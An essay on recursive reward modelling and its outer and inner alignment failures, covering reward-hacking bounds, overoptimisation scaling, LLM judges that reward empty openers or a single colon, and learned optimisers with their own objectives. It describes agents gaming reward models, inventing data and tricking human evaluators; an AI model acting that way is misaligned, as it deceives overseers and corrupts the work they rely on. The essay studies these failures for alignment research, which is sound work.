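# Outer and inner alignment in recursive reward modelling

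## Training agents with reward models, one level on top of another

Recursive reward modelling is a proposed way of training AI systems on tasks whose results people cannot judge unaided. People first train a system on work they can judge, then use that system to help them judge the next, more capable one, and so on. Leike, Krueger and colleagues, most of them at DeepMind, set out the method in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018). The method can fail in two ways. People may train for the wrong thing, which is a failure of outer alignment, or they may train for the right thing and still get a system that pursues something else, which is a failure of inner alignment.

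The method builds on reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts itself to get more of it. Games provide that number readily, since an Atari game keeps score and a board game has a winner. Answering email or running a business has no built-in score. Success is defined only by the intentions of the person who wants the task done, and ready-made formulas are poor substitutes. Leike and colleagues give the example of BLEU, a standard automatic measure of translation quality. It tracks real quality badly, and systems that optimise it directly produce degenerate output.

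### The reward-modelling loop

When a task has no score to train on, reward modelling learns one. The *agent* does the task, and a second model, the *reward model*, learns from human judgements to score what the agent does. These scores are the agent's reward.

1. The agent acts. It plays a stretch of a game, say, or writes an answer to a question.
2. A person looks at some of this behaviour and judges it, with a score or by saying which of two attempts is better.
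3. The reward model trains on these judgements until it can predict them, including for behaviour that no person has looked at.
4. The reward model scores the agent's behaviour in bulk.
5. A reinforcement learning algorithm updates the agent so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. The changed agent acts again, often in new ways, and the person judges samples of that.

Leike and colleagues want the agent and the reward model to keep learning at the same time, because in early experiments agents learned to exploit a reward model that had stopped learning.

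Engineers train a reward model instead of having a person give the reward directly, mostly because direct feedback would take too much of the person's time. An agent may need weeks of real-time play to learn one Atari game, and nobody can comment on every move. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a research plan from Google DeepMind, treats this as a budgeting problem in which human oversight is expensive and its budget is fixed, while a reward model is a cheap approximation that engineers can apply far more widely.

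The loop also lets a person train an agent to do things that the person cannot do. To teach a long game by demonstration, a person would have to know which moves deserve the credit for a win, but a person who only judges outcomes can leave that to the agent's training. Because the reward model is separate from the agent's behaviour, one can also ask whether the reward model matches the person's intentions and, separately, whether the agent matches the reward model.

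Developers of language models now routinely use this single loop, which they call reinforcement learning from human feedback. *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models* (Sodhi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes reward models as its main mechanism and reports that OpenAI has trained them on millions of human preference judgements.

### Two assumptions

Leike and colleagues rest the approach on two assumptions and stress that its success is not guaranteed. One is that a model can learn a person's intentions to a sufficiently high accuracy. They argue that most people manage to read the intentions of others, and that machine learning has already picked up concepts nobody can define crisply, such as what makes a picture look like a cat and not a dog. They concede that trained models do badly on inputs unlike their training data and on inputs crafted to fool them, but regard this as relevant to the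 assumption without contradicting it. That seems fair, since the assumption as worded concerns what the right model and training algorithm could do, but it gives little assurance about any particular reward model. They also give no figure for "sufficiently high", and the accuracy needed presumably depends on how strongly the agent is trained to maximize the scores.

The other assumption is that, for many of the tasks people care about, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour. "Easier" can mean requiring less labour or fewer insights, and the assumption also has a counterpart in the theory of computation. For example, finding a round trip that visits every town on a map exactly once can take exponential time in the worst case with known algorithms, but anyone can check a proposed trip quickly. Problems whose solutions are quick to check form the class NP, those that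 are quick to solve form the class P, and computer scientists widely believe that the two classes differ. Leike and colleagues take this belief as support for their assumption. The support is rather weak for the cases at issue here, such as research papers, because they lack an error-free checking procedure like the one for round trips.

The assumption that an output is easier to judge than to produce fails when the whole output is "yes" or "no", because judging the answer is then as hard as finding it. Leike and colleagues reply that the person can also ask for an explanation, which is typically easier to evaluate than to produce. This works only to the extent that people can tell a sound explanation from a persuasive bad one, and *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* warns of convincing explanations given in bad faith.

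### Adding levels

A person cannot judge some outcomes without help. The domain may be too technical, as with raw machine code, or too complex, as with a large company's network. The effects may also appear too late, as when someone introduces a new gene into an ecosystem. For such tasks, Leike and colleagues propose repeating the reward modelling loop. In step 1, a person trains agent A1 by plain reward modelling. In step k, the person trains agent A(k) and agent A(k−1) helps judge the outcomes. It might summarise large amounts of data, look up background information or solve a part of the evaluation that the person gives it. Each step is a *level*, which consists of a person, a *helper* from the level below (except at level 1), a reward model that learns from their joint judgements, and the agent in training.

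In one of their examples, an agent runs experiments and writes a research paper, while a second agent helps the person review it. Adding a third agent underneath makes a sequence of three.

A1 checks single statistical analyses. It might report that a drug trial counted three measurements from each patient as three separate patients. A person with training in statistics can confirm this without help, and the first reward model is trained on such judgments.

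A2 reviews whole papers. A person would struggle to say whether a ten-page review is right, so A1 helps. If A2 objects to the regression behind the main result, A1 checks that regression, and it can also check analyses that the review did not mention. The person then judges the review, and the second reward model learns from these judgements.

A3 does research and writes papers. The person judges each paper using A2's review. The third reward model learns to predict those verdicts, and A3 trains on that model's scores.

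The helper at each level must have a simpler and narrower job than the agent it helps to judge, or the sequence can't get started. A3 still writes the whole paper, and only the *evaluation* of the paper is divided up. A level can also have several helpers for different aspects of one outcome. *AI Alignment*, a survey by Ji, Qiu and colleagues (2023), gives the example of an agent that draws up a plan for a city. One helper assesses the traffic, and further agents below it assess road width and public transport.

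Dividing up the evaluation is hard. If the person and the helpers neglect some aspect of the outcome, the agent may push that aspect in any direction. For example, if no one at level 3 checks whether the data behind a paper exist, A3 has no incentive to collect them. Leike and colleagues suggest that one agent could propose a breakdown of the evaluation and another could look for what it leaves out. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* still identifies choosing simpler subproblems for the helpers as the method's main difficulty.

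With each added level, the person does a smaller share of the judging. Leike and colleagues compare the arrangement to a company in which each manager evaluates only the people directly below, with help from other teams, all the way up to the chief executive. The comparison is helpful, though it assumes that staff are good at their jobs and want to do them. Leike and colleagues also doubt that engineers would train the agents one after another. Training them together might work better, since each helper would practise on the material it will actually meet. The agents might even be copies of one model in different roles.

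Evidence is mixed on whether a helper makes a person a better judge. Ji and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment in which criticisms written by a model helped people spot flaws they might have missed. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 items, including plans for unsafe actions and transcripts that might contain deception. Some raters worked alone. Others saw three candidate answers with reasons, or a version of the task that a model had split into parts and mostly filled in. The majority view of three raters was correct 62.5% of the time without help, 61.7% with the candidate answers and 64.5% with the split task. With help, raters became more accurate on items that the model got right by itself. But on items that it got wrong, which matter most for oversight, their accuracy fell from 36.7%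 to 20.6% with the candidate answers and from 36.2% to 21.8% with the split task.

This evidence counts against assuming that having a helper improves a person's judgement by default, but it doesn't refute recursive reward modelling. The raters were online workers rather than experts, Shi and colleagues present the comparisons as observational, and nobody had trained the assisting models on whether their help led people to correct verdicts.

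Above the first level, the method remains largely a proposal. OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022) includes it among the techniques the company wanted to use for tasks that people can no longer evaluate reliably, such as finding every flaw in a scientific paper. In 2026, Shi and colleagues still list it as a proposed mechanism. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* describes it in a few lines, then gives most emphasis to debate, a related scheme in which two AI systems argue before a human judge.

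### A plan and its largest weakness

The recursion has a compact logical form, which Leike and colleagues adapt from earlier work on debate. With a single level, the agent proposes some behaviour x, and the person checks whether it is good enough. Write φ(x) for "x passes". Success then amounts to showing that

∃x. φ(x)

or in words, "there is an x that passes". The agent's job is to find the x, and the person only has to evaluate φ for the x on the table.

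Now add a level. A2 proposes a plan x. The plan is too large for the person to assess, so A1 answers with y, the largest weakness it can find in the plan. The person considers whether y really is a weakness and how serious it is, and passes or fails the plan on that basis. Write φ(x, y) for "plan x passes in spite of objection y". A2 does well if φ(x, y) is true and A1 does well if it is false, so A2 is in effect looking for a plan that survives every objection:

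∃x ∀y. φ(x, y)

The statement "there is an x such that for all y, φ(x, y)" covers every possible objection y to a plan x, but the person examines only one. If A1 reliably finds the worst objection and the plan survives it, the plan would have survived the rest. This lets the person judge the plan without checking every objection, but it makes that judgment depend on the helper, A1. If A1 misses or withholds a fatal flaw, the person learns only that the plan survives the objection A1 raised.

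A sequence of k levels corresponds to a formula with k quantifiers, alternating between "there is" and "for all". Leike and colleagues observe that practically every formal statement of interest to mathematicians can be written with a finite number of these quantifiers, and infer that the method could cover a very wide range of tasks. The inference assumes an idealised setting in which agents always find the best move and the person never misjudges φ. The formula also allows only pass or fail, although real verdicts come in degrees.

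### The same recursion as Amp(M)

Discussions of alignment commonly use a second notation, Amp(M), short for amplification. In *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, Hubinger (2020) uses it for the procedure in which a human H answers a question with access to a model M. In recursive reward modelling the question is always some version of "how good is this outcome?", so Amp(M) is a person judging an outcome with M's help. Hubinger describes recursive reward modelling as training M to maximise the reward obtained by reward learning on Amp(M).

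Hubinger describes the same process as Leike and colleagues, but he numbers the agents from 0, while they start from 1.

| Level | The agent's task | Who judges it | In Hubinger's notation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A1 checks single statistical analyses | a person alone | H judges M0 |
| 2 | A2 reviews whole papers | a person with A1 | Amp(M0) judges M1 |
| 3 | A3 does research and writes papers | a person with A2 | Amp(M1) judges M2 |

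In Leike and colleagues' numbering, Amp(A(k−1)) judges A(k). The match is exact if the agents are one model at successive stages of training, as Hubinger draws it. He notes that recursive reward modelling also allows a separate model at each level.

Recursive reward modelling is most similar to what Hubinger calls imitative amplification, but the two methods train M differently. In imitative amplification, engineers train M to give the same answers as Amp(M), so M stays close to what a person with help would have said. In recursive reward modelling, they train M to score highly on a reward model that learned from Amp(M). M could therefore produce ideas no human would have had and strategies whose benefits appear only in the long run. Hubinger counts both as possible gains in capability and as possible dangers.

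### Where outer and inner alignment come in

Leike and colleagues already had a name, the reward-result gap, for the difference between the reward model and the reward that the agent seems, from its behaviour, to be optimising. The causes they list are mostly mundane, such as rewards that come too rarely or an agent that explores too little.

In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) identified a more unusual cause of the reward-result gap. A trained network might itself search for outputs that do well by some internal objective, and that objective might differ from the one its engineers trained it on. They called closing the gap between these two objectives the inner alignment problem, and closing the gap between the training objective and what the programmers intended the outer alignment problem.

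In 2020 Hubinger framed outer and inner alignment as questions to ask of any training proposal, and applied them to both single-level and recursive reward modelling. The *outer alignment* question is whether people would like a model that pursued the objective it was trained for. In reward modelling that objective is a high score from the reward model, so the answer depends on whether the scores are right in the situations the agent reaches. The *inner alignment* question is whether the trained model actually pursues that objective rather than another. The survey by Ji and colleagues restated both questions for recursive reward modelling in 2023. Both Hubinger and Ji and colleagues apply the inner question to the reward model as well as the agent, since each is a trained network, so it applies to six models in the three-level example.

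Sodhi and colleagues found a small example of outer misalignment. A reward model trained on people's comparisons of web page designs gave a higher score to a page with a stronger layout, even though its buttons were broken. An agent that maximised such scores could produce many attractive pages that do not work. For an example of inner misalignment, suppose that the third reward model scores research papers perfectly, but the best papers during training also happened to report surprising results, and A3 learned to aim for surprise. Its papers may keep earning high scores until it meets a question whose true answer is unsurprising.

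Leike and colleagues hoped for an argument like mathematical induction that would cover the whole recursion. A person can judge A1 directly, which would establish the first step. If an aligned helper always led to an aligned agent one level up, every later agent would be aligned too. The researchers left open whether small mistakes grow or fade out over successive levels. For the step from A2 to A3 to hold, the person and A2 together must judge papers well enough to produce an accurate reward model, and A3 must then pursue what that model rewards. A2 was trained the same way one level earlier, so the quality of its help at level 3 is limited by the second reward model and by what A2 itself learned to pursue.

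## Outer alignment as accuracy where the agent goes

For a single reward-modelling loop, Hubinger reduces the question of outer alignment to whether, in the limit of training, the reward model is correct wherever the agent believes it is "on distribution", that is, in situations like those the agent trained on.

Outer alignment requires more than accuracy on the training data. Engineers can test a reward model by holding back some of the human judgements and checking whether the model predicts them. Suppose the level 3 reward model, which scores research papers, predicts 95% of the held-back judgements. Those judgements were of papers that A3 wrote at an early stage. A3 then changes in whatever way raises its scores, so the 95% figure doesn't apply to the papers it writes afterwards.

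The change in A3's papers isn't random either. A paper can score highly because it is good or because the reward model overrates it, and training towards high scores favours both kinds. If the reward model badly overrates one paper in a thousand, a test on ordinary papers will barely reveal the fault, but an agent that discovers how to write such papers may write nothing else. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), describes the general pattern. Early in training, high scores correspond to real quality. Strong optimisation then moves the agent towards outputs that the reward model's training data barely covered, where superficial signs of quality dominate the score.

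Hubinger's condition requires the reward model to be right only in situations where the agent keeps working, because he also wants the agent to halt when a situation is too unlike its training. But whether the agent halts depends on its own estimate of how familiar the situation is. If A3 treats a strange dataset as an ordinary one, it will keep working, and the reward model's errors about strange datasets will start to matter.

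Hubinger doesn't predict whether reward modelling would meet the condition. He thinks it depends on how good the human feedback is, how hard it is to train an agent to recognise unfamiliar situations, whether the agent can trick the person into thinking it is doing well, and whether the reward model itself becomes an optimiser. For the recursive method, he imagines every level trained to perfection and draws the result as a tree, in which each person consults a model trained by reward modelling on another person, who has another model to consult. He calls it a very open question whether this tree is aligned.

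### Wrong labels and wrong generalisation

A reward model can give a paper the wrong score because the human judgements in its training data (the labels) are wrong, or because it generalises wrongly from correct labels to papers that nobody judged.

Suppose that A3 starts to invent data. If the person can't tell and approves the papers, the labels are wrong, and a reward model that predicts the person's judgments perfectly will reward A3 for inventing data. Suppose instead that the person catches and rejects every invented dataset, but all of them happen to come with clumsy tables. The reward model may learn to mark down clumsy tables rather than invented data, in which case it can still reward A3 for invented data that are neatly presented.

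To tell the two apart, one can show the person the paper that the reward model overrated. If the person rejects it, the model generalised wrongly, and adding this verdict to the training data will help. If the person approves it, more labels from the same person will only confirm the mistake, unless they have more time, better evidence or better help.

It also matters whether label errors are random. Given enough data, a reward model can average out random errors, such as an occasional wrong button press. But if a rater consistently prefers confident prose, the model learns to prefer it too, however many labels the rater gives. When a model assisted the raters in Shi and colleagues' study, their errors were systematic, clustering on the items that the model got wrong. Replacing people with an AI judge causes the same problem because, as Wang and colleagues point out, the reward then inherits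 the judge's blind spots.

*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) addresses the concern that human feedback becomes less reliable as AI systems become more capable. It proposes modelling what the evaluator believed about the system's behaviour and interpreting the feedback in that light. For example, a person might approve a paper because they believe A3 really ran the experiment it reports. Given that belief, the approval is evidence that the person values experiments, not that they value reports of experiments that never took place. The idea is attractive because it could extract a correct lesson from an incorrect label. However, it requires an accurate model of the evaluator's beliefs in exactly the cases where the evaluator was fooled.

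### How far a correlation carries

Complete correctness is more than anyone can expect of a reward model. One could ask instead for a reward that no amount of optimisation can turn against the true reward, but this turns out to be nearly as demanding: earlier theoretical work found that only rescaled copies of the true reward qualify. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, ask for less. They assume only that the score and the true reward are correlated across the behaviour of some *base agent*, such as the language model before reinforcement learning. They then prove a lower bound on how much true reward a trained agent gains:

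[J(π, R) − J(π₀, R)] / σ ≥ (1/r) · ( [J(π, S) − J(π₀, S)] / s − √((1 − r²) · χ²) )

- π₀ is the base agent and π is the agent after training.
- R is the true reward and S is the score that training uses in its place, here the reward model's score.
- J(π, R) is the average true reward that agent π earns, with later steps counting for less. J(π, S) is the same average for the score.
- σ and s are the standard deviations of the true reward and the score across the base agent's behaviour. Dividing by them puts both gains in comparable units.
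- r is the correlation between true reward and score, again across the base agent's behaviour. It must be above 0.
- χ², the chi-squared divergence, measures how far the trained agent has moved from the base agent. Take each combination of situation and action, and ask how many times as often the trained agent produces it as the base agent does. Average this ratio over the trained agent's behaviour and subtract 1.

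If the two agents behave identically, χ² is 0. If the trained agent does only things that together made up 1/22 of the base agent's behaviour, and keeps their relative proportions, χ² is 21. If the trained agent does anything the base agent never did, the bound doesn't apply.

To prove this, we split the score into a part that tracks the true reward and a remainder that doesn't. Across the base agent's behaviour, the remainder averages 0 and has a standard deviation of √(1 − r²), in units of s. A shift of size χ² can raise the average of any quantity by at most its standard deviation times √χ². So at most √((1 − r²) · χ²) of the gain in score can come from the remainder, and the rest must come from the part that tracks the true reward.

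Suppose a reward model has a correlation of 0.9 and an agent has raised its score by 2 standard deviations. The same limit on averages applies to the score, so this gain requires a χ² of at least 4. At 4, Laidlaw and colleagues' bound guarantees a true gain of about 1.25 standard deviations. The guarantee shrinks as χ² rises and reaches 0 at about 21.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, sharpen this result. They consider every true reward that has correlation r with the score and solve for the one under which the trained agent does worst. In the same units, the true gain is then at least r times the gain in score, minus √(1 − r²) times the square root of χ² less the squared gain in score. For the example above, the two bounds come to:

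| χ² | Guaranteed true gain (Laidlaw and colleagues) | Guaranteed true gain (Liu and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.25 | 1.80 |
| 10 | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| 21 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 30 | −0.43 | −0.42 |

The sharper bound is much better for small shifts, but it stops guaranteeing an improvement at the same point. This cut-off is more troubling because the sharper bound is the actual worst case. Past a χ² of 21, there are possible true rewards that give the same correlation of 0.9 on the base agent's behaviour, but under which the trained agent is worse than the base agent. A test that measures only this correlation on the base agent's behaviour cannot rule out these rewards.

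A χ² of 21 is also fairly small. Suppose that an agent writes 100 answers and returns the one with the highest score. If the scores follow a bell curve, its score rises by about 2.5 standard deviations and χ² is about 49. With a correlation of 0.9, the true reward could then fall by about 0.6 standard deviations in the worst case. If the true reward and the score jointly follow a bell curve, the true reward instead rises by about 2.3, so the worst case is very pessimistic here. A better reward model helps a great deal. Raising the correlation from 0.9 to 0.99 raises the cut-off for a score gain of 2 from 21 to about 200.

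### Penalties for moving away

The bound suggests training the agent on its score minus a penalty for diverging from the base agent. Developers of language models already do this, but they measure the divergence with Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence instead of χ². KL averages the logarithm of the ratio between the trained and the base agent's probabilities, whereas χ² averages the ratio itself. The χ² penalty is therefore much larger for an agent that produces things the base agent almost never did.

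Laidlaw and colleagues tried several penalties in five environments where they could check the true reward or a stand-in for it. One was a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars share the road with human drivers. The true reward was low total commuting time, and the score was average speed. With ordinary drivers, high speeds go with short commutes. Training without a penalty produced self-driving cars that blocked the on-ramps. Traffic already on the highway then moved freely and average speed rose, but the cars on the ramps waited indefinitely, and the true reward fell from about −2,300 to −57,000.

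In Laidlaw and colleagues' language model experiment, a large reward model stood in for the true reward and a smaller one supplied the scores for training. The base model earned a true reward of 16.37. Training without a penalty reduced this to 9.16, while training with a KL penalty raised it to 16.81 and with a χ² penalty to 16.94. The penalties clearly prevented the collapse, but the difference between them is smaller than the variation across repeated KL runs. These results use the best penalty strength for each method, and identifying that strength from the results requires access to the true reward. Laidlaw and colleagues found that even the large reward model could be exploited with enough optimisation, so they did not train a model on it for comparison.

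For a chatbot that answers once, it is enough to compare the two agents' choices of answer. In longer tasks, small differences in choices can lead to very different situations. In one simulation, an insulin controller's score penalised the cost of insulin, and a controller that gave only slightly less insulin than the base controller at each step ended up with glucose levels far outside the healthy range. Penalising differences in dosing didn't help in this simulation, where the true reward, in thousands, was −72.6 for the base controller and −74.8 with a χ² penalty on doses. The true reward improved to −47.6 when the penalty also covered the glucose levels that the controller reached. An agent like A3, which runs experiments over many steps, has the same problem, and an engineer who only checks that its individual actions look normal could miss it.

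### Measuring overoptimisation

*Overoptimisation* is training against a reward model past the point where the true reward stops rising. It can begin while the agent is still better than the base agent it started from. Reward hacking, as Laidlaw and colleagues define it, begins later because it requires the agent to become worse than the base agent.

*Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) describes how Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured how overoptimisation develops in a 2023 study. They used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judges, so they could compute a stand-in for the true reward at every point. The gold reward first rose in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, then levelled off and fell while the score the agent trained on kept improving.

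Gao and his co-authors also varied the amount of preference data but found no clean law for it. Aouad and colleagues set out to supply one. In their theoretical model, the true rewards of possible answers follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Each question makes a random fraction p of all answers relevant. A reward model learns from M comparisons between pairs of answers, and an agent may move a KL divergence of at most K from its starting point. They prove that the agent's average gain in true reward is at most

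σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The formula combines two limits, and the smaller one sets the ceiling. An agent that has to stay close to its starting point can't be very selective, which gives the limit in K. The limit in M exists because M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, and nothing is known about the others. The best of n draws from a bell curve lies about √(2 · log n) standard deviations above the average, which grows extremely slowly with n. With p set to 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the ceiling by about 37%. Aouad and colleagues conclude that K should grow roughly in line with log(pM), since a smaller K wastes data and a larger one risks overoptimisation.

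This theorem by itself explains why the gain levels off but not why it falls. Aouad and colleagues' proof uses an ideal reward model, whose score for each answer is the best possible estimate given the comparisons. With such a model, the agent's average score always equals its average true reward, so optimizing harder never lowers the true reward. A fall therefore requires a reward model that scores some answers higher than the evidence supports, as actual reward models evidently do.

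To test the law, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard. They sampled 600 answers to each of 1,000 questions from a smaller language model, paired them up, and used the gold model to choose the better answer in each pair. They then trained reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons. For 128 new questions, each reward model picked the answer it scored highest out of N, with N up to 8,192, and they recorded the highest gold reward it reached at any N.

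For the smallest reward model, a curve in √(log M) accounted for 99.2% of the variation in this peak, compared with 57.1% for a straight line in M. A curve in log M did almost as well, at 99.0%, and the tests could not separate the two curves at this size, though they could for the two larger reward models with clean labels. Aouad and colleagues then added noise that changed 33.6% of the labels, and the √(log M) curve still accounted for about 95 to 96% of the variation. This supports the idea that reward models can average out random label errors. It is not evidence about consistent errors, because the gold model was both the judge and the standard of truth.

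Another limit is that the experiment didn't train any agent with reinforcement learning. Its methods selected or reweighted answers that an existing model had written, so they couldn't reach answers that model wouldn't produce. Aouad and colleagues also found each peak by looking at the gold reward, which engineers in a real project can't see. I would be wary of using the law to set a safe training budget for a new agent, but it is good evidence that collecting more comparisons of old answers has sharply diminishing returns.

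### Judges that accept empty answers

In much current training, a language model instructed to grade answers gives the scores. This judge plays the role of the reward model, though it may not have been trained on human judgements of the task, and it can make surprisingly crude mistakes.

*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports a training run in which a language model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, judged the agent's answers by comparing them with a reference solution. Training collapsed, and the agent began to produce short openers such as "Solution" or "Let's solve this problem step by step" with no reasoning after them. The judge consistently gave these a positive reward. Further tests showed that many strong judges could accept such openers, and that even a single colon could earn a reward.

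The judge had the correct solution every time, so missing information can't explain this. A person would hardly accept a colon as the solution to a mathematical problem, and few developers would have thought to test the judge with one. Training exposed the fault because it pushed the agent towards whatever earned reward. *Revealing Behavioral Plasticity in Large Language Models* (2026) cautions that weaker judges may also accept very long incorrect answers as correct and so mislead training, but it doesn't present this as a measured result.

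Agents can also learn to give no answer when a fixed formula supplies the reward. *Better Call Reward* (Sahoo and Shenk, 2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter language model on yes-or-no legal questions, with a reward that depended only on the number of citations, the amount of legal jargon and the length of the answer. On 320 test questions, the share of responses with a properly formatted answer fell from 90.0% to 10.9%, and overall accuracy fell from 50.0% to 7.2%. Accuracy on answered questions rose from 55.6% to 65.7%, but the trained model answered only about 35, too few to show an improvement. The fall in overall accuracy seems to come more from missing answers than from lost ability.

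It is less clear that the model learned to avoid committing to an answer. Responses had a limit of 256 tokens (word fragments), but the reward favoured longer ones. Responses grew until they hit the limit, which may have cut off the answer, since it was supposed to come last. Sahoo and Shenk acknowledge that they can't separate the two explanations without testing the model at a higher limit. The reward was also a poor proxy from the start, because its correlation with correctness hovered around 0 during training. Laidlaw and colleagues' definition excludes scores uncorrelated with the true reward, so this result is better evidence about carelessly designed rewards than about good reward models that fail under optimisation.

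### Feedback during training

The most direct remedy for wrong generalisation is *online feedback*, in which people keep judging the agent's current behaviour and the reward model keeps learning from their judgements.

If A3 learns to present invented data in neat tables, and the person can tell that the data are invented, the next batch of judgements will include rejected papers with neat tables. The reward model then lowers its scores for such papers, and A3 loses the incentive to write them. An exploit that earns high reward also tends to spread through the agent's behaviour, which makes it more likely to turn up in the sample. A person who reads 500 papers has about a 61% chance of never encountering an exploit that occurs in one paper in a thousand, but is practically certain to see one that occurs in every tenth paper.

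In the bound, online feedback moves the base agent forward. The relevant χ² is the distance from the behaviour that people judged most recently, which can stay small even if the agent ends up very far from where it began. But each round needs a new correlation, r. If the person's judgements become less accurate as A3's papers become more sophisticated, r falls from round to round, and the same small step is less safe later in training than at the start.

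Cost limits how much of the agent's behaviour people can judge. *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, an essay on OpenAI's alignment work, notes that fine-tuning a model about the size of GPT-3 took around 50,000 comparisons and 300,000 training episodes, and that people could have labelled every episode by hand. Training runs of that size could in principle avoid wrong generalisation altogether, because the reward model would never have to score an episode that people hadn't labelled. Labelling every episode becomes less realistic as tasks get longer. Reviewing 300,000 research papers would take far more work than reading 300,000 chatbot answers, which is a large but ordinary labelling job.

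Online feedback doesn't correct wrong labels. It may even make them worse, because training can now lead the agent to exploit the person's blind spots as well as the reward model's. Hubinger's worry that the agent might trick the person applies fully here, so it matters how well the person can judge with the help of the agent from the level below. Feedback also comes only after the agent has acted, so it can reduce the reward for a harmful action that the agent repeats, but it can't undo the harm done the first time.

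Two recent surveys are less optimistic than Leike and colleagues about training both models together. Wang and colleagues argue that agents and evaluators that adapt to each other often come to share blind spots instead of removing them. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, warn that performance by independent criteria may stagnate or decline while the models adapt to each other. The disagreement is probably smaller than it looks. New judgements correct the reward model if they come from someone who can see the fault, but each round entrenches the error if they come from another model with the same weaknesses or from a person the agent has learned to impress. A project that relies on online feedback therefore needs some judgements from outside the loop, such as those of experts who spend far longer on a few papers than the usual raters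 can.

### Reusing a reward model

A reward model that has worked well for one agent may fail when used to train another. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Duan and colleagues tested this by using learned reward models to train new agents from random starting points, in environments with a small number of states and in simulated control tasks with continuous movement. They found failures that evaluations of the original agent do not detect. The severity seemed to depend on the reward model's design and on the behaviour in its training data. They call for more evaluations that retrain an agent from scratch.

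The failure makes sense if online feedback corrects the reward model only around the behaviour the agent tries. Suppose the original A3 never tried inventing data because it had found that careful analysis raised its scores. Nobody needed to teach the reward model about invented data, and the original agent's good performance conceals that gap. A new agent starts from a different point and explores in a different order, so it may try inventing data first, and with a frozen reward model nobody will correct the scores it receives.

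Timing may add to this, because a reward model trained alongside an agent is trained on a lot of that agent's recent behaviour, which is mostly competent if the agent is successful. The reward model can then lose accuracy on the clumsy behaviour that a new agent produces early in training. The original agent's success is therefore evidence about the whole training process, including the ongoing corrections, but only weak evidence about the final reward model.

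In Laidlaw and colleagues' terms, r depends on both the reward model and the base agent. Changing the base agent changes r, and the new agent may do things the old one never did, for which the bound gives no guarantee. An engineer who replaces A3 with a newer model should therefore measure the reward model again on the newer model's behaviour, even if the task and the person's standards stay the same.

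### Halting on unfamiliar ground

Penalties keep the agent near behaviour that people have judged, and online feedback extends the range of behaviour they have judged. For situations that neither covers, Hubinger proposes training the agent to detect when its situation is too unlike those in training and to halt. If this works, the reward model's accuracy in such situations doesn't matter, because the agent never acts in them.

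If the detector is too lax, the agent carries on where its reward model gave it bad training or none. If it is too strict, A3 stops at every dataset with an unusual format, and a person has to step in so often that the agent saves little work. Making the detector stricter reduces the first error but increases the second. How far both can be reduced together depends on how hard it is to train such a detector, which Hubinger considers an open question.

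A detector of unfamiliar situations may also miss new behaviour in familiar ones. For example, A3 can invent data while working on an ordinary question with ordinary software, and nothing in its surroundings would trigger the detector. Laidlaw and colleagues' χ² covers this case in principle, because it compares combinations of situation and action. But it is an average over all of the agent's behaviour, so it can limit how often the agent acts strangely but does not identify individual strange actions in time to prevent them.

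Hubinger includes halting in what he calls *narrow* reward modelling, where the agent works on one particular problem or in one domain, and he acknowledges that narrowness could make the systems much less useful. He describes recursive reward modelling as a non-narrow version of the method and doesn't mention halting there. The omission is understandable because each level exists to take on tasks that people could not evaluate before. If A3 halts whenever a research question differs much from those in its training, it will stop at many of the questions people wanted its help with.

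## Inner alignment of the agent

Even if engineers solve every problem in the previous section and build a perfect reward model at level 3, A3 can still turn out badly. Such a reward model scores every research paper exactly as the person intends, however strange the paper. However, it only scores what A3 does, and A3 could have learned many different things that earn the same scores in training but lead to different papers later.

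The most common way for an agent to fail is to learn too little. Suppose the best papers include a replication, but A3 never tries one during training. A3 then never writes such a paper, even though the reward model would have scored it highly. Leike and colleagues point out that even an agent that learns optimally from its evidence can miss the best behaviour if it explores too little.

This failure is one form of the reward-result gap. Leike and colleagues define the gap using inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward that would explain an agent's behaviour. An agent that skilfully pursues something other than the reward model's scores therefore also has a reward-result gap.

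An agent that skilfully pursues an objective other than the one it was trained on can score very well until its situation changes. This makes it harder to detect than an agent that has learned too little, which usually has low scores.

### Learned optimisers

Training is a kind of search. A learning algorithm adjusts a network's parameters and keeps the changes that do better by a criterion that engineers choose, which Hubinger and colleagues call the *base objective*. For A3, this is the average score from the reward model. A network that runs its own search, for example by comparing several possible experiments before choosing one, is a *learned optimiser* (their "mesa-optimiser"). Its search also needs a criterion, and nobody chooses this one, which is called the model's *own objective* (their "mesa-objective").

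If the learned optimiser always finds the best behaviour for its own objective, two lines describe the whole arrangement:

θ* = argmax over θ of E[ O_base(π_θ) ]

π_θ = argmax over π of E[ O_own(π | θ) ]

- θ is a setting of the network's parameters, and θ* is the setting that training selects.
- π_θ is the behaviour of a network with those parameters.
- O_base is the base objective and O_own is the model's own objective, which depends on θ.
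- E is the average over the training situations.

The base objective O_base applies only to the behaviour π_θ, so training can't distinguish between two versions of O_own that lead to the same behaviour. A better reward model makes O_base more accurate but doesn't change this.

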